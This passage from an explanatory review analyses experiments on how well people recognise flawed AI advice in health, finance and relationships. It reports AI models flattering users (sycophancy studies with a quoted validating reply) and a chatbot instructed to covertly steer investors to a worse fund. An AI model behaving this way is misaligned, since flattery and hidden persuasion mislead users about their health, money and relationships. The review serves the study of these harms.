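The accuracy of a recognition rate depends on its reference standard, the independent judgement of which answers were flawed. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves, without asking a clinician. Shekar and colleagues used physicians, but an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if none of the four physicians had called it inaccurate. One "yes" and three "maybe" grades were enough for that label, and "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation.

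Combining the grades also hides disagreement. The researchers gave three points for a yes, two for a maybe and one for a no. Three yeses and a no add up to 10 points, the same as two yeses and two maybes, although in the first case one physician found an error that the other three didn't.

The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they were grading. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to grade answers from AI and doctors without telling them which were which. These six gave the AI answers 8.1 out of 9 for accuracy and the doctors' answers 8.2. Three of the original physicians graded the same answers knowing the source, and gave the AI answers 7.0 and the doctors' answers 8.1. The two groups were different people, but they gave the doctors' answers nearly the same score, so knowing the source probably explains much of the gap between their scores for the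 AI answers.

Harsh grading can make laypeople look worse at spotting flawed answers than they are. Suppose that half of the low-accuracy answers were sound, and that participants doubted those 5 percent of the time, as they did the high-accuracy ones. To reach the overall figure of 13 percent, they would have had to doubt 21 percent of the flawed answers, and their d′ would be about 0.8 instead of 0.5.

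Bean and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by starting from British clinical guidelines and revising each scenario until three doctors agreed on the right level of care. The other four doctors' lists always included the condition on which the scenario was based. Levels of care also show whether an answer was too cautious or not cautious enough. But this agreement is little evidence of how often doctors would agree on ordinary questions, because the researchers rewrote the cases to remove disagreement.

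The choice of cases can also change how much flawed advice researchers find. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. OpenAI's health tool recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but for a dangerous complication of diabetes it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. By contrast, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* found that 90 percent of recommendations by ChatGPT, Gemini and a British symptom checker matched the reference level. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital, but these were well-known emergencies, which are an easier test than a set that includes borderline cases.

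*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) points out that the same advice can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another, so graders outside the laboratory need the patient's history as well as the answer. They also need the exact wording of the advice. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalised with hallucinations. His physicians couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

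Even judges can disagree about what an answer leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives an example in which a clinician and an AI judge both called an answer incomplete. The clinician said it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI judge said it lacked advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A study that recorded only their verdicts would count this as agreement.

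Laypeople seem to judge completeness differently from physicians. Shekar's participants rated high-accuracy AI answers as more complete and satisfactory than doctors' answers, but physicians who didn't know the source of the answers found no clear difference in completeness. Patients can find mistakes in their own medical notes when they know the facts, but when a warning is missing, they have no statement to compare with what they know.

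None of these experiments sorted the flawed answers by type and compared how often people recognised each, so there is only indirect evidence that laypeople miss omissions and wrong urgency most. Wrong urgency may also be hard to recognise because one answer can suggest different levels of urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a reply about dizziness that combined advice on self-care, a list of symptoms that would require urgent care and a request for more information. A physician might find this reply reasonable, but a lay reader could take it to mean that they can stay at home.

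Someone who goes to an emergency department unnecessarily may learn within hours that nothing was wrong, but false reassurance can take much longer to discover. DeVerna and colleagues note that a user who is diagnosed late may never connect the delay with a chatbot's advice that the symptoms were harmless.

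## Experiments with financial advice

Health experiments depend on physicians to decide which answers are flawed, and physicians sometimes disagree. Researchers can use arithmetic instead to judge some financial advice. If two funds hold the same shares, the one with lower fees leaves the saver with more money. Economists call the more expensive fund "dominated", meaning that it is worse whatever the market does. Advice to buy it is flawed regardless of the saver's age, plans or willingness to take risks.

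### Two funds and a certain answer

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment built around such a choice. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 acted as investors and the others as advisers or as a bank. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and decided once how many of them to put into an index fund every period. The index had a 70 percent chance of rising by 30 percent each period, and otherwise fell by 10 percent. After deciding, investors learned the fees of two funds that both tracked this index.

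| | Fee on each purchase | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 units | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 units | 3% |

An investor who puts in x units buys x − 2 units' worth of fund A and keeps 91 percent of what they grow into. In fund B she buys x − 6 units' worth and keeps 97 percent. Both purchases grow at the same rate, so fund A is better if

0.91 × (x − 2) > 0.97 × (x − 6)

which is true when x is below 4/0.06, or about 66.7. For every 50 units put in, the investor keeps 43.68 units in fund A and 42.68 in fund B, before growth. For every 100 units, she keeps 89.18 in A and 91.18 in B. Investors could choose only whole numbers, so one fund was always better and the researchers knew which.

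A shortcut is to turn the purchase fee into a percentage and add it to the other fee. For someone investing 50 units, fund A costs 4 + 9 = 13 percent and fund B costs 12 + 3 = 15 percent. The researchers chose the fees so that the fund with the lower sum is always the right choice.

Other experiments lack such a clear standard. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one in which the models argued for either a stable fund or a risky one. Either fund could suit a particular person, so participants who followed the advice hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

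Few personal decisions, however, include a dominated option, one that is worse than an alternative whatever happens. Claiming her pension early pays Suzy more than waiting if she dies before 79, so arithmetic alone can't show that the advice to claim early was flawed.

### What good and bad advice did

One group of investors chose a fund without advice. The others first exchanged messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, or with another participant. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. They instructed the chatbot to steer investors towards its fund without admitting it, and paid human advisers £2.50 if the investor chose theirs. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99 percent of 1,000 test cases, so its bad advice came from the instructions.

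| Adviser | Chose the better fund after good advice | Chose the better fund after bad advice | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Another layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund.

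Greubel and colleagues don't calculate d′ or the criterion. The values in the table come from counting every choice against the adviser's fund as a doubt. Investors went against the neutral chatbot 34.4 percent of the time when its advice was bad and 12.8 percent of the time when it was good, so d′ is −0.40 − (−1.14), or about 0.73.

Investors told good advice from bad about equally well whether it came from the neutral chatbot or a layperson, and chance could easily explain the gap between the scores of 0.73 and 0.82. Their criterion for accepting advice differed much more. They accepted the chatbot's advice more readily, which helped them when it was good and hurt them when it was bad.

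Investors who ignored their adviser would have done about as well at telling good advice from bad. They would have picked the better fund 63.7 percent of the time whatever the adviser promoted, and so gone against 63.7 percent of the bad advice and 36.3 percent of the good, which gives a d′ of 0.70. Talking to the chatbot therefore changed which fund people chose without making them noticeably better at judging its advice.

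Investors would still choose better with such a chatbot than alone unless more than about 45 percent of its advice was bad, assuming they responded to it in the same way however often it was wrong. Ordinary chatbots have no instructions to promote a worse fund. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that their advice broadly fits life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and spend over a lifetime, although its quality also depends on what users ask.

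The researchers looked into why the chatbot persuaded more people than human advisers did. Most investors sent only one message to either kind of adviser, and both kinds based their arguments mostly on the fees. An AI model rated how persuasive the conversations were on a nine-point scale, without being told who had given the advice. It gave the chatbot's conversations 6.2 and the human advisers' 4.7. This difference statistically accounted for most of the chatbot's advantage, but investors may also have trusted the chatbot because they knew it was an AI.

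The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers ran them on different days. For example, 37 percent of the investors without advice came from Europe, compared with 54 percent of those with lay advisers. Adjusting for such differences had little effect on the main results.

### A bank's interest and users' satisfaction

Some investors learned that a bank provided their chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. The researchers expected this information to make investors more sceptical, but those who received it followed the advice about as often as those with the neutral chatbot.

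However, the disclosure was only a general warning, because investors didn't know which fund would earn the bank its bonus. Naming the fund might have worked better. Still, Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products, and explicitly labelling the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

Investors were a little less satisfied with bad advice than with good. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 when it was bad and 4.08 when it was good. For the bank's chatbot, the ratings were 3.76 and 3.98. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a company to review its chatbot's advice. A company with thousands of ratings might notice that its chatbot had started to recommend the wrong fund, but a single rating would be a poor guide to the quality of the advice, since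 people who received bad advice were still fairly satisfied on average.

The researchers also asked investors how confident they were that they had picked the better fund, but they don't report the answers separately for good and bad advice. It is therefore unclear whether the people the chatbot misled doubted their choice.

### Rejecting advice without seeing the flaw

An investor who chooses against the advice hasn't necessarily recognised a flaw in it. Most investors without advice chose fund B, including 88 percent of those who had invested enough to make it the better fund and 72 percent of those for whom fund A was better. Many may simply have picked the fund with the lower management fee, a common rule for choosing funds.

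An investor with this habit will go against any chatbot that promotes fund A. If B is the better fund for her, the calculation counts a recognised flaw, and if A is better, it counts a false alarm. The results for the neutral chatbot show how much this matters:

| Better fund for the investor | Went against bad advice | Went against good advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 16% | 26% | −0.3 |
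| Fund B | 48% | 5% | 1.6 |

Investors for whom fund A was better rejected good advice more often than bad advice. Comparing only investors whose chatbot promoted the same fund removes the effect of a general preference for B. This gives a d′ of about 0.6 for either fund, so investors had some ability to tell when the advice was wrong for them.

Financial knowledge gave limited protection against bad advice. The investors for whom B was better scored higher on financial literacy and made the right choice 88 percent of the time on their own, but bad advice from the neutral chatbot cut that to 48 percent.

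Following bad advice doesn't prove that an investor missed the flaw. Choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 6 pence on average, so an investor with a vague suspicion had little reason to do the arithmetic.

Studies that record only whether people follow advice can't show whether they recognise bad advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. An AI then recommended either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio. After seeing the recommendation, 81 percent revised their choices, and nearly all of those moved towards it, typically about halfway. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. Either portfolio might suit some employees, so the experiment shows how strongly the AI influenced them but not whether they could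 have recognised a bad recommendation.

Advice seems to have less effect on decisions when people already know what they want. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a £97 prize they might win to give to charity. Neither a conversation with ChatGPT nor one with another person changed how much they gave. People probably have firmer views on giving to charity than on which combination of fund fees is cheaper.

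### How early advice builds trust

People's opinion of an adviser they have used before can affect how they judge the next piece of advice. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues tested this on 1,274 Australian adults in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (2014) and published a later version as *First Impressions Matter* (2018).

Participants watched videos of two actors playing financial advisers, who gave opposite advice on four topics. After each pair of videos, participants chose whose advice they would follow, and each right choice earned them an entry in a prize draw. The researchers combined eight pairs of advisers, four orders of topics and eight patterns of good and bad advice to make 256 versions of the experiment.

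Before the main experiment, the researchers asked 240 other people to label each piece of advice good or bad. Labelling measures recognition more directly than choosing between funds. The first three columns below come from this group, averaged over the two orders in which they saw the advice. The last column comes from the main experiment.

| Good advice | Recognition rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Chose the good advice when comparing advisers |
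|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the index fund with the lowest fees | 58% | 34% | 0.6 | 68% |
| Spread money across many companies | 66% | 21% | 1.2 | 81% |
| Combine several retirement accounts | 70% | 7% | 2.0 | 90% |
| Use an inheritance to pay off credit card debt | 82% | 9% | 2.3 | 93% |

People found advice about fees the hardest to judge, even though the bad advice nearly contradicted itself. The adviser said that index funds are almost identical, then said "you get what you pay for" and recommended avoiding the cheap ones.

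These rates may be higher than in ordinary life, because participants were looking for bad advice and could compare two answers. Agnew and colleagues cite an Australian study of real meetings with advisers in which over 80 percent of clients said they trusted their adviser, although only 5 percent had received good advice.

At the end of the main experiment, participants compared the two advisers' trustworthiness and competence. Some advisers gave good advice on an easy topic, then bad advice on the two hard topics (fees and spreading investments), then good advice on another easy topic. Participants rated them as highly as advisers who had been right all four times. Other advisers were also right half the time, but on the hard topics instead of the easy ones, and participants trusted them less than any advisers except those who were always wrong.

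This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first impression, because the trusted advisers were right on the last easy topic as well as the first. But when the first topic was easy, advisers who began with good advice got better ratings than those who began with bad advice, regardless of the advice that followed. *First Impressions Matter* also reports that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad.

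Participants also relied on credentials. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser with the label "Certified Financial Planner", regardless of the quality of the advice. The label is a real Australian qualification, but people can't easily tell real qualifications from fake ones. In an earlier test, they ranked two invented titles, including "Master Financial Planner", above three of the four real ones.

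### How unclear advice can increase trust

A follow-up experiment with 2,003 people examined why trust in an adviser can grow even when the client can't judge the advice. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, compared two ways of updating an opinion. If λ is the client's estimate of the chance that an adviser is good, and s is the chance that a good adviser gives good advice, then after clearly good advice the new estimate is

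sλ / [sλ + (1 − s)(1 − λ)]

The researchers assumed that a good adviser gives good advice 75 percent of the time and a bad adviser 25 percent of the time. A client who starts out 60 percent sure that an adviser is good becomes 82 percent sure after one clearly good recommendation. If she can't judge the next three recommendations, and she is rational, she stays at 82 percent. A client with confirmation bias, the tendency to read unclear evidence as support for what one already believes, counts all three as good advice and ends up 99 percent sure, even if all three were bad.

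The researchers estimated that 63 percent of participants updated their opinions in the biased way. They also asked participants whether they would pay a certain price for an hour with each adviser. In one example calculated from the model, a client would pay $176 more for the adviser who made the better first impression. After three unclear recommendations, the premium rises to $214 for a biased client and stays at $176 for a rational one. These amounts are rough, because participants didn't pay and the model assumes that everyone updates in one of two ways.

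Someone who keeps using an adviser may therefore become less likely to discover an old mistake. A chatbot can make a good first impression on simple questions, where users can check its answers. If users treat the chatbot as these participants treated the actors, they will also trust it on harder questions about pensions and investments, where they can't check the answers.

An adviser's manner can build trust too. Participants in a laboratory study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults the same recommendations in the style of an AI, a financial planner or an online community. The style affected their judgements more broadly than a label naming the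 source did, and people preferred the planner's style even without a label. Because the recommendations stayed the same, the experiment can't measure how often people recognise poor advice, but it shows that presentation can change how much people trust the same advice.

### Why returns reveal bad advice slowly

Investors in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues could hardly have told from their payout that they had chosen the worse fund. Someone who invested all 100 units in each period would receive between 385 and 1,512 units from the better fund, depending on the index. The worse fund would pay about 2 percent less in every case. A payout of 900 units could come from either fund, so an investor would also need to know what the other fund had paid.

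Real savers can't detect an extra charge of one percentage point a year by watching their own balance, as in the earlier example. Comparing the fund with a similar, cheaper one removes much of the noise, but not all of it. Suppose that the difference between the two funds' yearly returns has a standard deviation of 5 points, so that it often strays by that much from its average. Over n years, the standard deviation of the average difference shrinks to 5/√n. By the usual 95 percent standard, a difference is unlikely to be chance if it is at least 1.96 times this amount. The one-point shortfall reaches that level when

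1 = 1.96 × 5/√n

so n is (1.96 × 5)², or about 96 years. Even then the saver would have only an even chance of passing the test, because the difference she actually observed would be smaller than one point about half the time.

In the meantime, the results can mislead the investor. After ten years, the worse fund would still be ahead about 26 percent of the time, and its owner might conclude that the advice had been good. After thirty years, she would typically have about a quarter less than she could have had. But her balance may still have grown every year, so she would have no loss to report in a survey.

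The wait depends heavily on the noise, falling to about 15 years if the standard deviation is 2 points instead of 5. Two funds that closely track the same index may differ little except in their fees, so an investor could notice the shortfall within a year or two, but only by comparing them.

Of the four topics that Agnew and colleagues tested, people were worst at telling good advice from bad when the topic was fees, even though comparing the two funds' fees takes only a minute.

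## Experiments with relationship advice

Researchers can use arithmetic to show that one fund is worse than another, but they need a different reference standard for advice about personal conflicts. In one conflict that researchers adapted from Reddit, a man's wife is six weeks pregnant, and his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks ago. At Christmas, the man quietly tells his parents about the pregnancy. When his siblings start to guess, he tells them too and asks them to keep it to themselves. His brother tells the wife who had the miscarriage, and she cries for the rest of the holiday. Reddit readers decided that the man was in the wrong, but GPT-4o decided that he wasn't.

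### Four substitutes for a right answer

One substitute is the verdict of many outside readers. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) explains that commenters can blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame no one or ask for more information. After 18 hours, a program takes the judgement in the highest-scored comment as the verdict. A narrow split can therefore look the same as near-unanimity, so *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps the full spread of judgements instead. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) notes that votes don't explicitly express a moral judgement and that early votes can influence later ones. The readers have no stake in the conflict, but they know only what the poster told them.

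A panel of counsellors would know better which questions a good adviser asks. But counsellors would read the same one-sided account, and they could disagree because they value loyalty or independence differently. Researchers could count advice as flawed only when nearly every counsellor rejects it, but they would then have to leave out contested cases, which may be the ones people ask about most often.

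The other person can supply missing facts. According to *ASIDE* (2026), partners can experience the same exchange very differently while believing that they understand each other. It cites 25 experiments in which people judged someone's view more accurately after asking for it, but not after trying to imagine it. But the other person also has a stake in how the advice is judged, and a frightened user may have good reason not to ask them. The other person's account may also contain facts that neither the user nor the chatbot could have known, and the advice isn't flawed for failing to consider them.

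Users' own later judgement of the advice takes their values into account, and researchers can get it by asking them. But outcome bias affects that judgement, and the advice can also bias it by persuading users that they were right all along. The measurement also becomes circular if advice counts as flawed only when the user comes to reject it, because the share of flawed advice that users never discover is then zero by definition.

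### How often AI models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) relied mainly on outside readers. It examined sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts support. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. They measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

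| Prompts | AI models endorsed the action | Humans endorsed the action |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Posts that Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Harmful actions | 47% | no comparison |

The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did. The 49 percent is a difference in percentage points, averaged over the first two rows. In the first row, the models endorsed the action more than twice as often as humans did.

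The figure in the second row is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster. A coin toss would also have cleared about half of these posters. To distinguish a bias towards the user from poor judgement, researchers would also have to measure how often the models clear posters whom the forum cleared.

The percentages for general advice and harmful actions count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. Most replies did neither, according to figures in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the action in about 25 percent of general requests, still about twice the human rate of 12 percent. For harmful actions, the models' rate falls from 47 to about 10 percent, although some of the remaining replies approved implicitly. The researchers tested models such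 as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts, including the one about the pregnancy. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit users' judgment that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight exchanges. Afterwards, all participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, on seven-point scales.

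| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the first experiment, participants rated how right they were in a conflict at about 5.3 after a sycophantic AI reply and 3.3 after a critical one. They had read the same conflicts, so many of them seem to have taken their view from the AI. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. About 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50 percent after sycophantic advice.

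Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted the AI 6 to 9 percent more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. A warm tone made no detectable difference to whether they felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. Participants trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

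If Reddit was right about the imagined conflicts, people who read the sycophantic replies mostly failed to reject flawed advice. The live chats don't support the same conclusion, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody judged who was at fault. They also instructed the critical AI to treat the user's actions as unjustified whatever the user said, so some participants who felt less in the right after talking to it may have followed flawed advice too.

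### Whether people notice

In the finding closest to a measure of recognition, participants described both kinds of AI as objective at the same rate. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports this result and concludes that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. Someone who had noticed that the AI would take their side whatever they said would probably not call it objective, and would probably trust it less. The models' wording may have hidden the bias. When a user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand their relationship.

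However, the evidence behind this finding is thin. According to the 2025 version of the paper, participants wrote a few sentences about the AI, and GPT-4o searched these for any mention of the AI being objective or unbiased. It found such mentions in 7 percent of the comments on the sycophantic AI and 8 percent of those on the critical one. Cheng and colleagues call this a limited exploratory analysis, since people may have thought the AI was objective without saying so.

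Even equal ratings wouldn't prove that participants failed to recognise poor advice. In the live chats, both AIs had instructions to take a fixed side, so neither was objective, and a participant who rated them equally objective was right. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the advice was wrong. A direct test would show users sound and unsound examples of both agreement and criticism, as judged independently, and ask which answers they doubted.

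In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on those who considered it more objective. People may be less guarded with an adviser that seems neutral, but they may also call one objective because it has already persuaded them.

People may think an adviser is biased because it disagrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. They saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. If people judge relationship advice in the same way, they will doubt sound criticism more readily than unsound agreement.

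Outsiders can easily spot sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 291 people each read someone else's conversation with a chatbot instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. They rated the chatbot on items such as whether it "showed excessive flattery". On a five-point scale, the sycophantic chatbots averaged 4.09 and the others 2.70, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation would be rated higher than a randomly chosen conversation from the other group about 95 percent of the time. In a second sample, the difference was 1.6 standard deviations.

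These readers had an easier task than ordinary users because the chatbots were at opposite extremes, the questions drew attention to flattery, and nobody was praising the readers themselves. They also judged the chatbot's behaviour, not whether its advice was sound. The more a chatbot seemed to be trying to please, the less they trusted it, but uncritical agreement had no clear relation to trust. A sycophantic chatbot that agrees without gushing could therefore be harder to spot.

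*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) asked users directly whether they had noticed a difference between two chatbots, although the task was technical. Twenty-four students tried to fix machine-learning programs, once with a more sycophantic chatbot and once with a less sycophantic one. They achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 percent with the other. In later interviews, only seven described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable. Five described other differences, and 12 had noticed none. One student thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions.

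### Whether agreement is a flaw

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal effect but raised questions about their method. Simanaitis (2026) quotes Meng's main objections in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. One is that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Another is that making AI less sycophantic could also make it seem less empathetic.

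In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI for advice, editing and a neutral outside opinion. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect AI to be neutral. Judgements by paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether the gap would be larger or smaller in a comparison with friends and relatives.

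Meng's objection matters for the claim that AI flatters more than people do. It matters less for whether the advice is flawed, because a friend's advice can be both normal and bad. The bigger difficulty in measuring how often people recognise poor advice is that a user who rejects the crowd's verdict may be right. The man with the pregnant wife could reasonably argue that his brother, whom he had asked to keep quiet, caused the distress.

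A good adviser sometimes agrees with the person asking. A woman who has left a violent partner may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found that Reddit users facing trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation for emotional support. They argue that removing it entirely may be misguided. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats validation as a matter of degree and a problem when excessive. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) describes a more specific fault, which is that a comforting reply can settle on one reading of a situation when the facts don't support any single reading. Competent judges could agree that such a reply was flawed without agreeing on who was to blame.

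Researchers can also test for unearned agreement without a crowd verdict by describing the same conflict to an AI from each side. If the AI tells both people that they aren't at fault, then either neither was or at least one of them got a wrong answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used paired descriptions like these in its tests of four versions of an AI. Someone who sees only their own conversation can't compare the two answers, but they could ask the AI to judge the conflict as the other person would describe it.

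### A neutral comparison and longer use

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation and had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from agreement and how much from condemnation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, created a neutral version by removing validating language from a model's replies in a second step.

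In the main study, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with an AI about personal problems over three weeks or used no AI. Those who used a sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those whose AI challenged them, but not detectably more than those who used a neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. Part of the effect in the *Science* experiments may therefore have come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. But blame and certainty aren't the same as feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones.

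Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI also became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt increasingly understood by the AI and kept rating its conversations as more helpful. There was no sign that repeated use made them suspicious, although the researchers didn't ask whether they had discovered any bad advice.

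People can notice some differences when they see the alternatives. In another of the studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 55 percent chose the sycophantic one as the AI they most wanted to continue with. These people tended to say it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Most people use only ordinary chatbots, which may already agree with them a great deal. Naveed and Fain found that an unmodified GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, matched users' stated views 72 percent of the time on one test. A version told to put accuracy first matched them 55 percent of the time, and a strongly sycophantic version 90 percent. About 400 people then discussed policy or improved emails with one of the versions. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying, but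 rated the unmodified model about the same as the sycophantic versions.

### Warnings about sycophancy

Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the *Science* study, says in Stanford's article that users know AI models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning users would help. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group read that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this can harm relationships and well-being.

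The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings made the AI seem less objective and less trustworthy, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but neither clearly changed how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings may still have had a small benefit, because the results are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in the feeling of being in the right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest.

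Every participant talked to a sycophantic AI, so the experiment could not measure the false alarm rate, meaning how often people doubt an AI that is not sycophantic. The warnings slightly increased doubts about the chatbot but did not clearly improve what people planned to do, so the choice of measure affects whether the warnings seem to have helped.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites studies in which some users who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. In the paper's mathematical model, even a user who fully understands the chatbot's strategy can be drawn into false beliefs, though less often.

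Warnings could also be more specific. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) proposes software that would alert users to individual sycophantic replies. The software was considerably less accurate on replies from AI models it wasn't trained on, so it might need retraining whenever a company releases a new model.

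## What happens after the conversation: follow-up trials, chat records and surveys

Most of the experiments described so far ended before anyone could act on the advice. To learn what people do with it, researchers can contact them again a few weeks later, study what they write to chatbots, or ask them in surveys whether the advice harmed them.

### A trial with a follow-up

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 British adults, run mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. Eight in nine then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while the rest, the control group, talked to it about a hobby. The researchers told everyone to treat the AI's advice with caution. Two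 to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants returned to report whether they had followed the advice.

| Conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal problem, all versions | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, AI knew the user's details | 77.7% |
| Personal problem, AI didn't know them | 73.6% |
| Hobby | 59.5% |

The chatbot also gave advice in the hobby conversations, about four suggestions for every ten exchanges, and most people said they had followed it. Discussing a personal problem raised the share who said this by 16 percentage points. Nobody observed what participants did, so some may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

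The researchers also examined whether people were more cautious about following high-stakes advice. An AI model rated the main suggestion in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People said they had followed even high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time, and how often they followed advice was not clearly related to the stakes. When the problem itself was very severe, 62 percent still followed the advice, although that was the lowest rate for any level of severity.

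Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust how much they rely on advice according to the stakes. The data don't rule out some adjustment, since the best estimate was that people followed advice slightly less often as the stakes rose, and the range of plausible values only just included zero. Most of the problems were also fairly minor, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions like selling a house or stopping a medicine.

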